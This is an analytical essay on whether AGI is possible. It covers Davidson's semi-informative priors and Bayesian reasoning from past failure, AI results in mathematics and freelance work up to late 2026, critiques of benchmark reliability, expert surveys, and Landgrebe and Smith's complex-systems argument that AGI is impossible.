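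The last input is the *definition of a trial*. Davidson tries defining it as a calendar year, a 1 percent increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, or a 1 percent increase in the most computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. Researchers' total work and computation were both growing quickly, so the second and third definitions would give many more trials by 2036 than the first. With the other inputs at their central values, the chance of AGI by then is 4 percent if trials are based on calendar years, 8 percent if on researchers' work, and 15 percent if on computation.

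### Where the figure of 1/300 comes from

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability from reference classes, groups of past cases that resemble the attempt to build AGI. He finds the class of ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build most informative. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out failed projects, so he lowers his estimate. His cautious estimate is a 25 percent chance of success in the first hundred years, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300. His optimistic estimate is 1/50.

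Other classes mostly give upper limits. Inventions that transform work and society are rare, perhaps two in all of history, which suggests that the chance of AGI in any one year should be below 1/130. In 2020, scientists were trying to build about ten technologies that could transform society. If each had a high annual chance of success, several should arrive every decade. That doesn't happen, so the annual chance should be below about 1/100. Mathematicians have solved notable open conjectures at a rate of roughly 1 in 170 a year. This class has the best data, but Davidson considers it the least relevant to AGI.

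He settles on a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100 and calls all of these arguments "fairly weak", but they greatly affect the answer. If each calendar year counts as a trial, 1/1000 gives a 1.5 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and 1/100 gives 8.9 percent.

For his final estimate, Davidson gives 30 percent of the initial weight to each of the three definitions of a trial and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then adjusts those weights for the failures up to 2020. This gives an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent). The ranges reflect different choices of inputs.

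These estimates date from 2021, and they deliberately use very little of what people knew even then. Davidson asks what someone should believe if they had been isolated since 1956 and received only a yearly note on the number of researchers, the computation they used and whether they had built AGI. This person would know nothing about what AI systems could do, so Davidson meant the result as a starting point, to be raised or lowered using other evidence. He thought the limits of AI systems at the time were a reason to lower the estimated chances of AGI in the following few years, and surveys of experts were a reason to raise them for the following decades.

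### When AI might be impossible

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that AI is possible and estimated when it will arrive. On that assumption, the model makes eventual success certain if the trials never stop. The argument from past failure is about whether AI is possible at all, and the same method can test that argument.

Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20 percent chance that AI was impossible. Assuming nobody has achieved AI yet, which some people now dispute, there have been 70 yearly failures by the end of 2026. How much those failures should change this person's estimate depends on how they expected research to go if AI was possible.

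Seventy straight failures were certain if AI is impossible, but had a 1/71 chance if it is possible and the attempts followed Laplace's rule. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds that AI is impossible by 71. The odds rise from 1 to 4 (a probability of 20 percent) to 71 to 4 (about 95 percent).

With Davidson's 1/300 and one virtual success as the starting point, the chance of 70 straight failures was 299/369, or about 81 percent. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds that AI is impossible by only 369/299, or about 1.23, which raises the probability from 20 percent to about 24 percent.

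Both people have seen the same seventy years. The table gives results for other starting points, all with a 20 percent initial chance that AI is impossible and one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | Even chance of success within | Chance of 70 failures if AI is possible | Chance that AI is impossible, after 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 1% | 95% |
| 1/10 | 9 years | 11% | 69% |
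| 1/20 | 19 years | 21% | 54% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 41% | 38% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 59% | 30% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 81% | 24% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 93% | 21% |

Davidson made the same calculation for the 64 failures up to 2020 and got slightly lower figures, as expected: 67 percent for a first-trial probability of 1/10, 29 percent for 1/100 and 23 percent for 1/300. In an online discussion he also gave 92 percent for Laplace's rule, but the correct figure for 64 failures is 94 percent. The difference doesn't affect his point.

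Only people who expected early success should treat long failure as strong evidence that AI is impossible. Someone who in 1956 gave AI an even chance of arriving within about twenty years, a more cautious forecast than Herbert Simon's in 1960, should now think AI is slightly more likely than not to be impossible. Someone who agreed with John McCarthy that it might take anything from five to 500 years has learned very little from the failure so far. A sceptic who points to seventy years of failure therefore has to explain why we should have expected success in that time. The early researchers' broken promises don't justify that expectation, because those researchers may just have been bad at forecasting.

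Greater optimism about AI in 1956 can even lower the estimated chance of success in the near future. With a 20 percent initial chance that AI is impossible, Davidson's estimate for 2036 is 7.9 percent if the first-trial probability was 1/50, but only 5.9 percent if it was 1/10. The easier someone expected AI to be, the more strongly the long failure suggests that it is impossible.

### Easy, hard or impossible

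The 95 percent figure also depends on almost ruling out, from the start, that AI is possible but slow to achieve. Laplace's rule treats all values of the annual chance of success as equally likely, so it gives only a 1 percent probability to that chance being below 1 percent. Someone who reasons this way is left with impossibility as nearly the only explanation when success doesn't come quickly.

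Suppose someone in 1956 gave 20 percent to AI being impossible, 40 percent to Laplace's rule, and 40 percent to Davidson's starting point of 1/300, which treats AI as possible but slow to arrive. After 70 failures, Laplace's rule falls to about 1 percent, impossibility rises to 38 percent, and Davidson's starting point rises to 61 percent. The failures count mostly against the idea that AI would be easy, and more than half of the probability lost by that idea goes to the view that AI is possible but slow.

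Davidson finds the same pattern when he leaves out the hypothesis that AI is impossible. He starts with equal weight on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020, the weight on 1/10 falls from a third to about 7 percent, and the weight on 1/1000 rises to 56 percent.

Counting failures also can't tell us whether AI is impossible or just very hard to build. If AI is possible but has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of arriving in the first year, then 70 failures had a probability of more than 99 percent, which is practically the same as if AI is impossible. Only another kind of argument, such as a proof or an appeal to a law of nature, could decide between the two. The difference matters a great deal for the claim that AI cannot be achieved. It hardly matters for anyone planning for this century, and Davidson raises the weight on impossibility a little to cover the chance that AGI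 is this hard.

The initial 20 percent is also open to dispute. Someone who began at 50 percent would end at 55 percent with Davidson's starting point and 99 percent with Laplace's rule. Davidson keeps the figure low for AGI because most experts think it feasible in principle and because humans are a working example of general intelligence. For the philosopher's stone, he would use a much higher figure, an earlier start date and a lower first-trial probability, which is his answer to the worry that his method would make any wild ambition look achievable.

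Past failure is weaker evidence if only recent years count as a fair test. Seymour Papert complained about judging computers by the machines of the 1950s, and one way to account for his complaint is to use a later start date. If failures count only from 2000, there have been 26. Under Laplace's rule, the probability that AI is impossible then rises to 87 percent instead of 95. From Davidson's starting point, it rises only from 20 percent to 21.

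### Are years really trials?

An obvious objection is that years of research, unlike coin tosses, are neither equal in effort nor independent. The Dartmouth proposal was for ten people to work for a summer, while by one count that Davidson cites, 22,400 people published AI research in 2019. Researchers also build on earlier work, and nobody could have achieved AGI in 1957 because too many things had to come first.

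Davidson accepts that the assumption is false. Counting researchers' work or computation instead of years deals with part of the problem, since a year with more of either then counts as more trials. To deal with the rest, he builds models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, in some versions one after another. In these models the annual chance of success is close to zero at first, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. But if he gives them the same chance of success in the first hundred years as the simple model, their annual chance after about fifty years is within a factor of two of the simple model's. This is because the models contain no information about how many steps remain, and after several decades there may be only one.

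The agreement disappears if we know that several independent steps remain. In Davidson's calculation using Laplace's rule, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20 percent if one step is left. If three are left, it falls below 1 percent, though the chance by 2120 is still 22 percent. A sceptic who could name three unsolved and unrelated problems would therefore have a good argument against AGI arriving soon, but a much weaker one against its ever arriving.

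The objection matters less to the question of impossibility than it seems to, because Bayes' rule needs only one number, the chance that researchers would still not have succeeded after seventy years if AI is possible. Dividing the time into equal trials is one way to estimate that chance. Someone who dislikes that method can estimate it directly, and the last two columns of the table will still correspond. A person who thinks the chance was 59 percent should put the probability of impossibility at 30 percent, whatever they think about how progress happens.

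A reader commenting on the copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* on the forum LessWrong also criticized the phrase "first trial". The reader denied that there was any clear-cut first trial or that it could have a sensible probability, saw no reason why it should be related to the success of later trials, and called the resulting estimate "useless".

The complaint about the name "first-trial probability" is fair, because nobody can say what the first attempt at AGI was, and asking for its chance of success invites a made-up answer. But the number can also describe a longer period. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 25 percent chance of success in the first century of research, and people can sensibly argue about that. Davidson sets the number this way, which also removes the problem with arbitrary units, because dividing the same century into months gives each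 month a smaller chance and leaves the total unchanged. Early trials are evidence about later ones only on the strong assumption that all of them share one unknown level of difficulty. The models with several steps are an attempt to relax that assumption.

It is harder to say why the figure should be 25 percent and not 5 or 60. Epoch AI notes that the conclusions depend heavily on the choice of reference classes. Davidson's reviewers suggested other classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and cheaply turning lead into gold, and he doesn't know what figures these would give. He presents the numbers as his judgments and encourages readers to substitute their own.

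### The reviewers

Several academics reviewed a draft. The economist Robin Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by contrasting papers whose assumptions are clear at the start with papers whose readers have to dig for them. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected that a final figure of 7.3 percent was too precise for such vague inputs. Davidson largely agrees about precision. The central calculation in the published report comes to 7.5 percent, which he gives as about 8, and he writes that anything beyond the first significant figure is not meaningful.

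Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who works on reasoning under uncertainty, called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but said he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He objected mainly to expressing so much uncertainty as one probability. We give heads a probability of one half both when we know a coin is fair and when we know nothing about how it is weighted, even though we know much more in the first case. Halpern would instead keep a set of probabilities, weight each by how much we trust it, and adjust the weights as evidence comes in.

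This could change people's decisions. In his reply, Davidson imagines someone choosing whether to invest in AI safety. Investing is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 in either case. The person has five estimates they trust equally, only one of which puts AGI near. Investing is therefore worth 3/5 on average, which is less than 1, so a person who wants the best average result won't invest. Halpern prefers a rule that limits possible regret. Investing when AGI is far away loses 1 compared with the better choice, and not investing when AGI is near loses 2, so by Halpern's rule the person should invest. Davidson replied that a single probability is adequate for people who go by averages, that he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and that comparing the two rules would require a much larger study of what people could do about AGI.

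Halpern also objected that the chance of success can change for reasons that no record of past trials would show. A government might turn against AI research, or one country might attack another to stop it from getting AGI first. He suspected that ten clever people could think of other factors missing from the report. Davidson agreed that it probably left out such "unknown unknowns", and said that readers should treat the results as one perspective on when AGI will arrive. These possibilities make the forecasts for 2036 and 2100 less reliable, but they have much less effect on the inference from past failure to impossibility, because the research since 1956 has already happened and no government or war stopped it.

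## Whether AI can still be said not to have succeeded

All these calculations count the seventy years up to the end of 2026 as failures. Few people would have objected to this in 2021, when Davidson published his report. But AI systems have since solved mathematical problems that no one had been able to solve, and the president of one AI company has reportedly suggested that the age of AGI may have begun. The second premise of the argument from the absence of prior success, that researchers have not succeeded, now needs checking.

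### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. Mathematicians have a formula for roughly how many prime numbers lie below any given number. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight limit on how far the formula can stray from the true count, as MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains.

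The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that Alpöge's code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the reasoning. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports that his own checks found no errors in the original or in a 76,000-line version that Anthropic staff posted five days later.

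Claude's claimed proof took months of work with an expert guiding the model, according to a *Quanta Magazine* report, one of the first reactions collected in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The report contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. In September OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) called the solution an incredible accomplishment.

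People are still some way from understanding the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's guide to it is 265 pages long and relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright. The difficulty mathematicians have in understanding the proof hardly counts against the machine.

A famous proof shows what AI can do at its best, on a problem that someone chose. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research group Epoch AI, tests every model on the same set of research-level problems. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days, and Tier 4 is the most difficult part. The problems have known answers, which Epoch keeps private. The model writes a short program that returns its answer, and it gets a point if the answer is right, even without a proof.

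When Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved three of its 48 problems, or 6.25 percent, according to Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4* (2025). In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds up to 98. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that later that month the model solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved.

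The two scores come from different versions of the exam. In June 2026 Epoch corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Some of the early models may have lost points to the examiners' mistakes, but most of the rise is real, because the best model of July 2025 would have scored less than half even if it had deserved a point on all nineteen.

### Paid work

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can often check whether an answer is right. Most paid work can't be checked so easily. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) took projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as architecture, video and game development, and gave the same briefs to AI agents, programs that can carry out a long task by themselves. Human judges rated the best agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5 percent of the projects.

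Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its newest model, Claude Fable 5.2. It reported about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which could answer almost every Tier 4 problem but still failed nearly four in five freelance jobs. The agents of 2025 mostly failed by doing poor work, leaving parts out, or handing over files that wouldn't open.

A score of 41.3 percent does not mean that AI is 41.3 percent of the way to human level. Humans would also score below 100 on the index, because a second competent architect wouldn't equal the first on every job. But the index includes only work that a client can describe in a brief and a freelancer can send back as files. It leaves out the parts of a job that depend on knowing the firm, dealing with colleagues over months, or noticing that the client has asked for the wrong thing.

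### Easy questions

AI systems also still get simple things wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 136 questions that most people find easy, and three close variants of each. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, and tested 18 models on them, most of them released after the questions were finished.

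On a single try, the five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also applied a much stricter standard, which required a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly on four tries each, or sixteen times in a row. The five models met this standard on 86 percent of the questions on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, met it on 92 percent. A company that wants to leave a model unsupervised has good reason to care about the stricter figure.

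The 86 percent is weaker evidence that AI falls short of people than it seems, though, because nobody asked people for sixteen correct answers in a row. Four people each tried the original version of every question once, with pen and paper. They were right 91 percent of the time, and all four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions. The comparison also isn't fair, because the researchers dropped questions that fewer than three of the four people could answer, which raises the people's score, and chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, which puts the models at a disadvantage.

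About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misreading a picture, often by miscounting objects or misjudging where something was. Extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. By contrast, people who tried the larger pool from which the researchers chose the questions did best on pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic. So the models' remaining weakness here is partly in interpreting images, which an AGI must be able to do if it is to perform virtually any cognitive task.

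### Are the scores real?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), the philosophers of AI whom Rapaport criticised, have a more general objection to all such evidence. They argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that high scores on standard tests, or benchmarks, mostly show that developers have become good at benchmarks. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, which can easily include the test questions and answers. Companies also choose which scores to publish and adjust their models to raise them. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

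Landgrebe and Smith's main example is SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in published software. The best systems scored nearly 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a version that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer test built to prevent such memorization, leading models at first scored only about 23 percent, though Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also longer and harder.

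The 59.4 percent amounts to 82 problems, about a sixth of the 500 in the test. OpenAI chose the 138 problems it audited because the model had failed them, so the rate among the rest may be different. Tests that reject correct solutions make a model look worse than it is, while memorised solutions make it look better. The audit shows that SWE-bench Verified was a bad measure by 2026, but it leaves unclear by how much, or even in which direction, the top scores were wrong.

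Other results support the objection better. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting security flaws in software. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a sceptical post on a company blog, points out that the model scored 39 percent on a version rebuilt without flaws already on record. The software around a model can affect its score just as much. OpenAI advertised 99.9 percent for the same model on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation that runs the test measured 62.7 percent with its standard set-up and 99.9 percent only with a different one.

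Examiners can test for leaked answers by hiding some questions from the developer. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18 percent of the 28 and 50 percent of the 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the next record-holder, GPT-5.4 Pro, solved 25 percent and 55 percent. If OpenAI had trained its models on the answers, they should have scored higher on the 28 problems it had access to than on the 20 it did not.

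Questions that nobody has answered are a better test because they have no solution to leak, as was true of the Riemann hypothesis. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with no human help and a budget of $300. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other leading models settled none.

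With more money and repeated attempts, Astra settled five problems in all. One, from 1931, concerns sets of numbers in which every selection gives a different total, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Erdős thought that no such set could be packed much more tightly than the powers of two. Astra proved that some such sets can be packed more tightly by any factor you like.

Two out of 68 is a low score, but solving any one of these conjectures would earn a human mathematician a paper in a leading journal. The design also addresses several of the mathematician Terence Tao's complaints about AI companies' announcements. He had objected that companies report their successes but not their failures, and rarely say what an attempt cost or how much experts helped. Adamczewski and Bloom report all 66 failures. They can't rule out that a solution recombines methods already in the literature, and they warn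 that a small change to a known method may solve even a famous problem. However, human mathematicians also recombine and adapt known methods, and the complaint about leaked answers was that the machine had merely looked them up.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training. The open problems are strong evidence against that prediction as it stands. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics is a special case, since their impossibility argument is that no mathematical model can capture what they think is the unpredictable behaviour of living things and societies. That reply would be consistent, but it would concede a lot, because original research in mathematics used to be an obvious example of what only people could do.

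They conclude, more modestly than their title suggests, that flawed benchmarks weaken the case that general intelligence has arrived but don't show that it can't. A sceptic who relies on past failure has to be equally careful, because if the benchmarks are too unreliable to show success, a low score on them is also poor evidence of failure.

### Which person, and which tasks?

Machines have already met the standard Turing set in 1950, that judges should be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who chatted with a person and with the language model GPT-4.5 took the model for the person 73 percent of the time. This came about 25 years later than Turing predicted, and hardly anyone responded by announcing that AI had been achieved.

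People in the field often complain that a task counts as intelligent only until a machine can do it, so the definition of success changes whenever they make progress. The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known version, that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Chess is the usual example. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue, which could only play chess, proved him wrong when it beat the world champion in 1997.

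Hofstadter's guess shows why the complaint is only partly right. People had treated chess as a sign of general intelligence, and they dropped it because it turned out to be a bad one. Changing the goal is unfair only when the new goal is harder than what people originally meant. The Dartmouth proposal of 1955 already covered every feature of intelligence, and a machine that can only play chess or chat for five minutes falls far short of that.

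Definitions can also be loosened, which makes success easier to claim. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to Li Shuiqing (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Has Arrived*, a Chinese report on the model's launch in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on a conference call that the model might be the start of the "AGI era". An EconoTimes report (2026) on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks, and so left open whether the model meets its definition. On the Remote Labor Index, Astra falls far short of outperforming humans at "most" work.

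There is still a serious case that AGI exists. No person can do everything, so it is unreasonable to require that of a machine. The best models can write, translate, program, pass professional exams and prove new theorems, a wider range of abilities than any one person has ever had. They beat the human volunteers on a single try at the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*. An average adult can't design a building or a video game, and so would fail nearly all the freelance projects that Claude Fable 5.2 still fails. If a person had this range of abilities and made the same mistakes with pictures, nobody would deny that they had general intelligence.

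Those who disagree point to how uneven AI's abilities are. In OpenAI's own tables, noze notes, Astra is fourth on one general index of model quality and last on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert questions. A person who starts a job badly usually improves over the following months, but the 2025 study by Hendrycks and colleagues found that storing long-term memories is among AI's worst weaknesses. An employer who needs a building designed compares the machine with an architect rather than an average adult, and in most of the freelance projects the professional still does better.

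The two sides agree about much of the evidence but disagree about whom "a person" refers to. The best systems of December 2026 are close to matching a typical adult at virtually any cognitive task, and exceed that standard in most written work, but they fall well short of someone who does the task for a living. The comparison with professionals fits better with why people care about AGI, which is that it could take over human work. By that standard, the premise that researchers have not succeeded is still true, though this was obvious in 2020 and no longer is.

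Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind who helped to popularise the term AGI, calls the lower standard "Minimal AGI", meaning an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people typically can. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance that it arrives before 2028 at more than 50 percent, provisionally 65 percent. He therefore treated it as not yet achieved, despite his optimism and his lenient definition.

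For the argument from failure, whether AI has already succeeded matters less than how fast it is improving. Someone who began with a 20 percent probability that AI is impossible and used Davidson's central assumptions would have raised it to about 24 percent after seventy failures. That calculation counts each year only as a success or a failure, so a year in which machines go from 2.5 to 41 percent of freelance projects counts the same as a year without progress. Suppose this person thinks such progress was half as likely if AGI is impossible as if it is possible. Bayes' rule then halves the odds that it is impossible, and the probability falls to about 13 percent, below the original 20 percent. The ratio of one half is only an illustration, but a sceptic who keeps the 24 percent estimate has to claim that this progress was just as likely if AGI is impossible as if it is possible.

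### How many experts have said "never"

Surveys of experts offer a different check, since experts may see obstacles that don't show up in test scores. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth for the fiftieth anniversary of the original meeting, organisers asked participants when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of those who answered, 41 percent said never, and another 41 percent said in more than fifty years.

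In four polls from 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when they expected machines to be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only about 4 percent answered "never" when asked for the year by which this would be 50 percent likely, while 16.5 percent did when asked for the year by which it would be 90 percent likely. Answering "never" to the 90 percent question means only that an expert couldn't imagine being that confident of any date, not that the expert thought such machines were impossible.

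The two polls asked questions too different to show that outright disbelief fell from 41 percent to 4 in seven years. "Every aspect of human intelligence" may include emotion and consciousness, and a person can easily doubt that a machine will ever simulate those and still expect it to do most jobs. The participants also differed, and the Dartmouth poll was informal and taken at one event. The results are better read as showing that few experts have rejected AGI in the sense that matters here, while many have rejected something more ambitious. This reading fits a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

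In a more recent survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76 percent of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches, with more data and computing power, would produce AGI. Ticong (2025) reported this result in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, under the headline claim that 76 percent of AI researchers consider AGI an "unrealistic goal". That claim seems to contradict the discussion above, but it is broader than the question the survey asked, and the article's text limits the doubt to existing technologies.

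Someone can hold that view and still be sure that AGI will arrive. Brooks expresses much the same view in his comparison with aircraft and rockets. The 76 percent is therefore relevant to how soon AGI might come and whether companies are spending their money wisely, but it provides almost no evidence about whether AI is possible. The judgment also dates from early 2025, and one of the reasons Ticong reports for it is that progress had plateaued. Scores have since risen from 6.25 to 97.6 percent on Tier 4 and from 2.5 to 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

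## Arguments that no amount of research could succeed

Surveys and test scores can make AGI look more or less likely, but only an argument about every possible method could show that it is impossible. A sound argument of that kind would establish that no undiscovered method could work, a premise the argument from past failure lacks. It would also defeat the argument from continued research, which assumes that AI is possible.

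AGI is defined by what a machine can do, so an argument that no amount of research could produce it would have to show that some human behaviour is impossible for any machine. Showing that a machine could behave as people do without understanding anything, or that one way of building it must fail, wouldn't be enough.

Rapaport's model for such a proof is Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which shows that no checker can correctly report, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Given any proposed checker, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the prediction is "stops", the program runs forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", it stops. Either way, the checker is wrong about this program. The proof doesn't depend on a survey of known methods, because the same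 argument applies to every checker that anyone could ever write.

### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Much shortened, their argument runs:

1. A computer can only carry out mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
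4. Therefore, no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

Faster computers would make no difference, because the obstacle is the lack of a model for them to run.

In this argument, a complex system is one whose parts change as they interact, which alters how they interact next. Such a system also takes in energy, doesn't settle into equilibrium, behaves differently in different surroundings, and has no fixed set of possible states. A clock is complicated but not complex in this sense, because its parts affect one another in fixed ways and an engineer can write equations for it. Conversation has some of the features of a complex system, since each remark can change what the speakers want and what their later remarks mean.

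The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Throws of a fair die are ergodic. One person who throws a die ten thousand times will average about 3.5, and so will ten thousand people who throw once each.

Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies the player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group of players grows by 5 percent a round. But one player who keeps going will win about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. The square root of 0.9 is about 0.949, so the player loses about 5 percent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the expected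 average after 100 rounds is about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents. A few very lucky players account for nearly all of the average, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to any one player.

Developers train an AI model by adjusting it until it makes few errors on a large set of past examples. A low error rate in training reliably predicts later performance only if the later situations come from the same distribution, meaning that the same kinds of situation turn up about as often as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human life, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic. They keep producing situations that no sample of the past represents, however large. A model could therefore do very well in training and in tests and still fail in use. Landgrebe and Smith don't think that writing the equations by hand would work either,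 so they conclude that an adequate model is unobtainable.

The gamble supports less of this argument than it seems to, because a few lines of code can model it exactly even though it is non-ergodic. The model even captures the fact that most players lose nearly everything. Landgrebe and Smith grant that the example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, so the argument has to rest on their other features.

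The step about training has a gap too. If the future differs from the past, a learning system has no guarantee of success, but neither do people, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't mean the system will fail. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that this is what they mean by intelligence. Since they are strict materialists, they must accept that some physical mechanism produces this ability, and they need to explain why no program could do the same.

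### Networks that can represent anything, and computers that can simulate anything

Defenders of AGI can answer this argument with two general results. Mathematicians proved the first, the universal approximation theorem, in 1989. They showed that a large enough neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can match any continuous function as closely as you like, provided the inputs stay within fixed bounds. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can produce it.

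Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that such a network exists, not that training on a finite amount of data would find it. They add that the theorem applies to fixed functions with bounded inputs, whereas the range of real-world situations is open and keeps shifting. They also doubt that a stable function exists to match.

The first reply is right, and it alone shows that the theorem does not prove AGI is feasible. The last is less convincing, because a function that takes a person's history as part of its input can give different responses to the same words on different days, as people do. In any case, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the capacity of neural networks to represent functions is not the obstacle.

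The other result is a principle that the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It holds that a universal computer, which for Deutsch meant a quantum computer, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate it.

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The first is that the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. The second is that a simulation needs the right equations and starting conditions. For a brain, that would mean the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has such a model or could take the measurements. The third is that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment.

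The last answer relies on too high a standard for AGI. The definition requires only that a program respond to whatever happens as one competent adult would, and no competent adult can predict an open environment either.

The answer about measurement is much stronger, but it changes Landgrebe and Smith's claim. They write that "in-principle simulability is compatible with" their view, because they deny only that anyone can obtain the models in practice. So AI may be possible in principle, and their claim is only that it isn't feasible. That would still defeat the argument from continued research, since research can't deliver what is beyond people's reach. But the claim is no longer like the unsolvability of the halting problem, because what people can obtain depends partly on what they discover. Landgrebe and Smith would have to rule out the relevant discoveries in advance.

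### Rapaport's two replies

Rapaport (2024) discusses this problem in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a response to Landgrebe and Smith's book. He objects, as he did to their work on conversation, that they show only that nobody now knows a method, not that none can exist.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but say that modelling complex systems would take an advance even more far-reaching than the calculus, and that leading figures have ruled this out, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority, and that two great physicists' doubts don't prevent somebody else from succeeding. The authorities also don't all agree. The textbook by Stefan Thurner and colleagues that Landgrebe and Smith rely on for their account of complex systems rejects the view that such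 systems are incomprehensible and calls them "algorithmic".

Rapaport's other reply would hold even if a perfect model of the brain were impossible. Landgrebe and Smith assume that the only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain in software, reproducing how it works as well as what it does. Most AI researchers would be satisfied with getting the same results by any method. Human abilities also vary widely, and an AGI only has to fall within that range, not match a particular person thought for thought.

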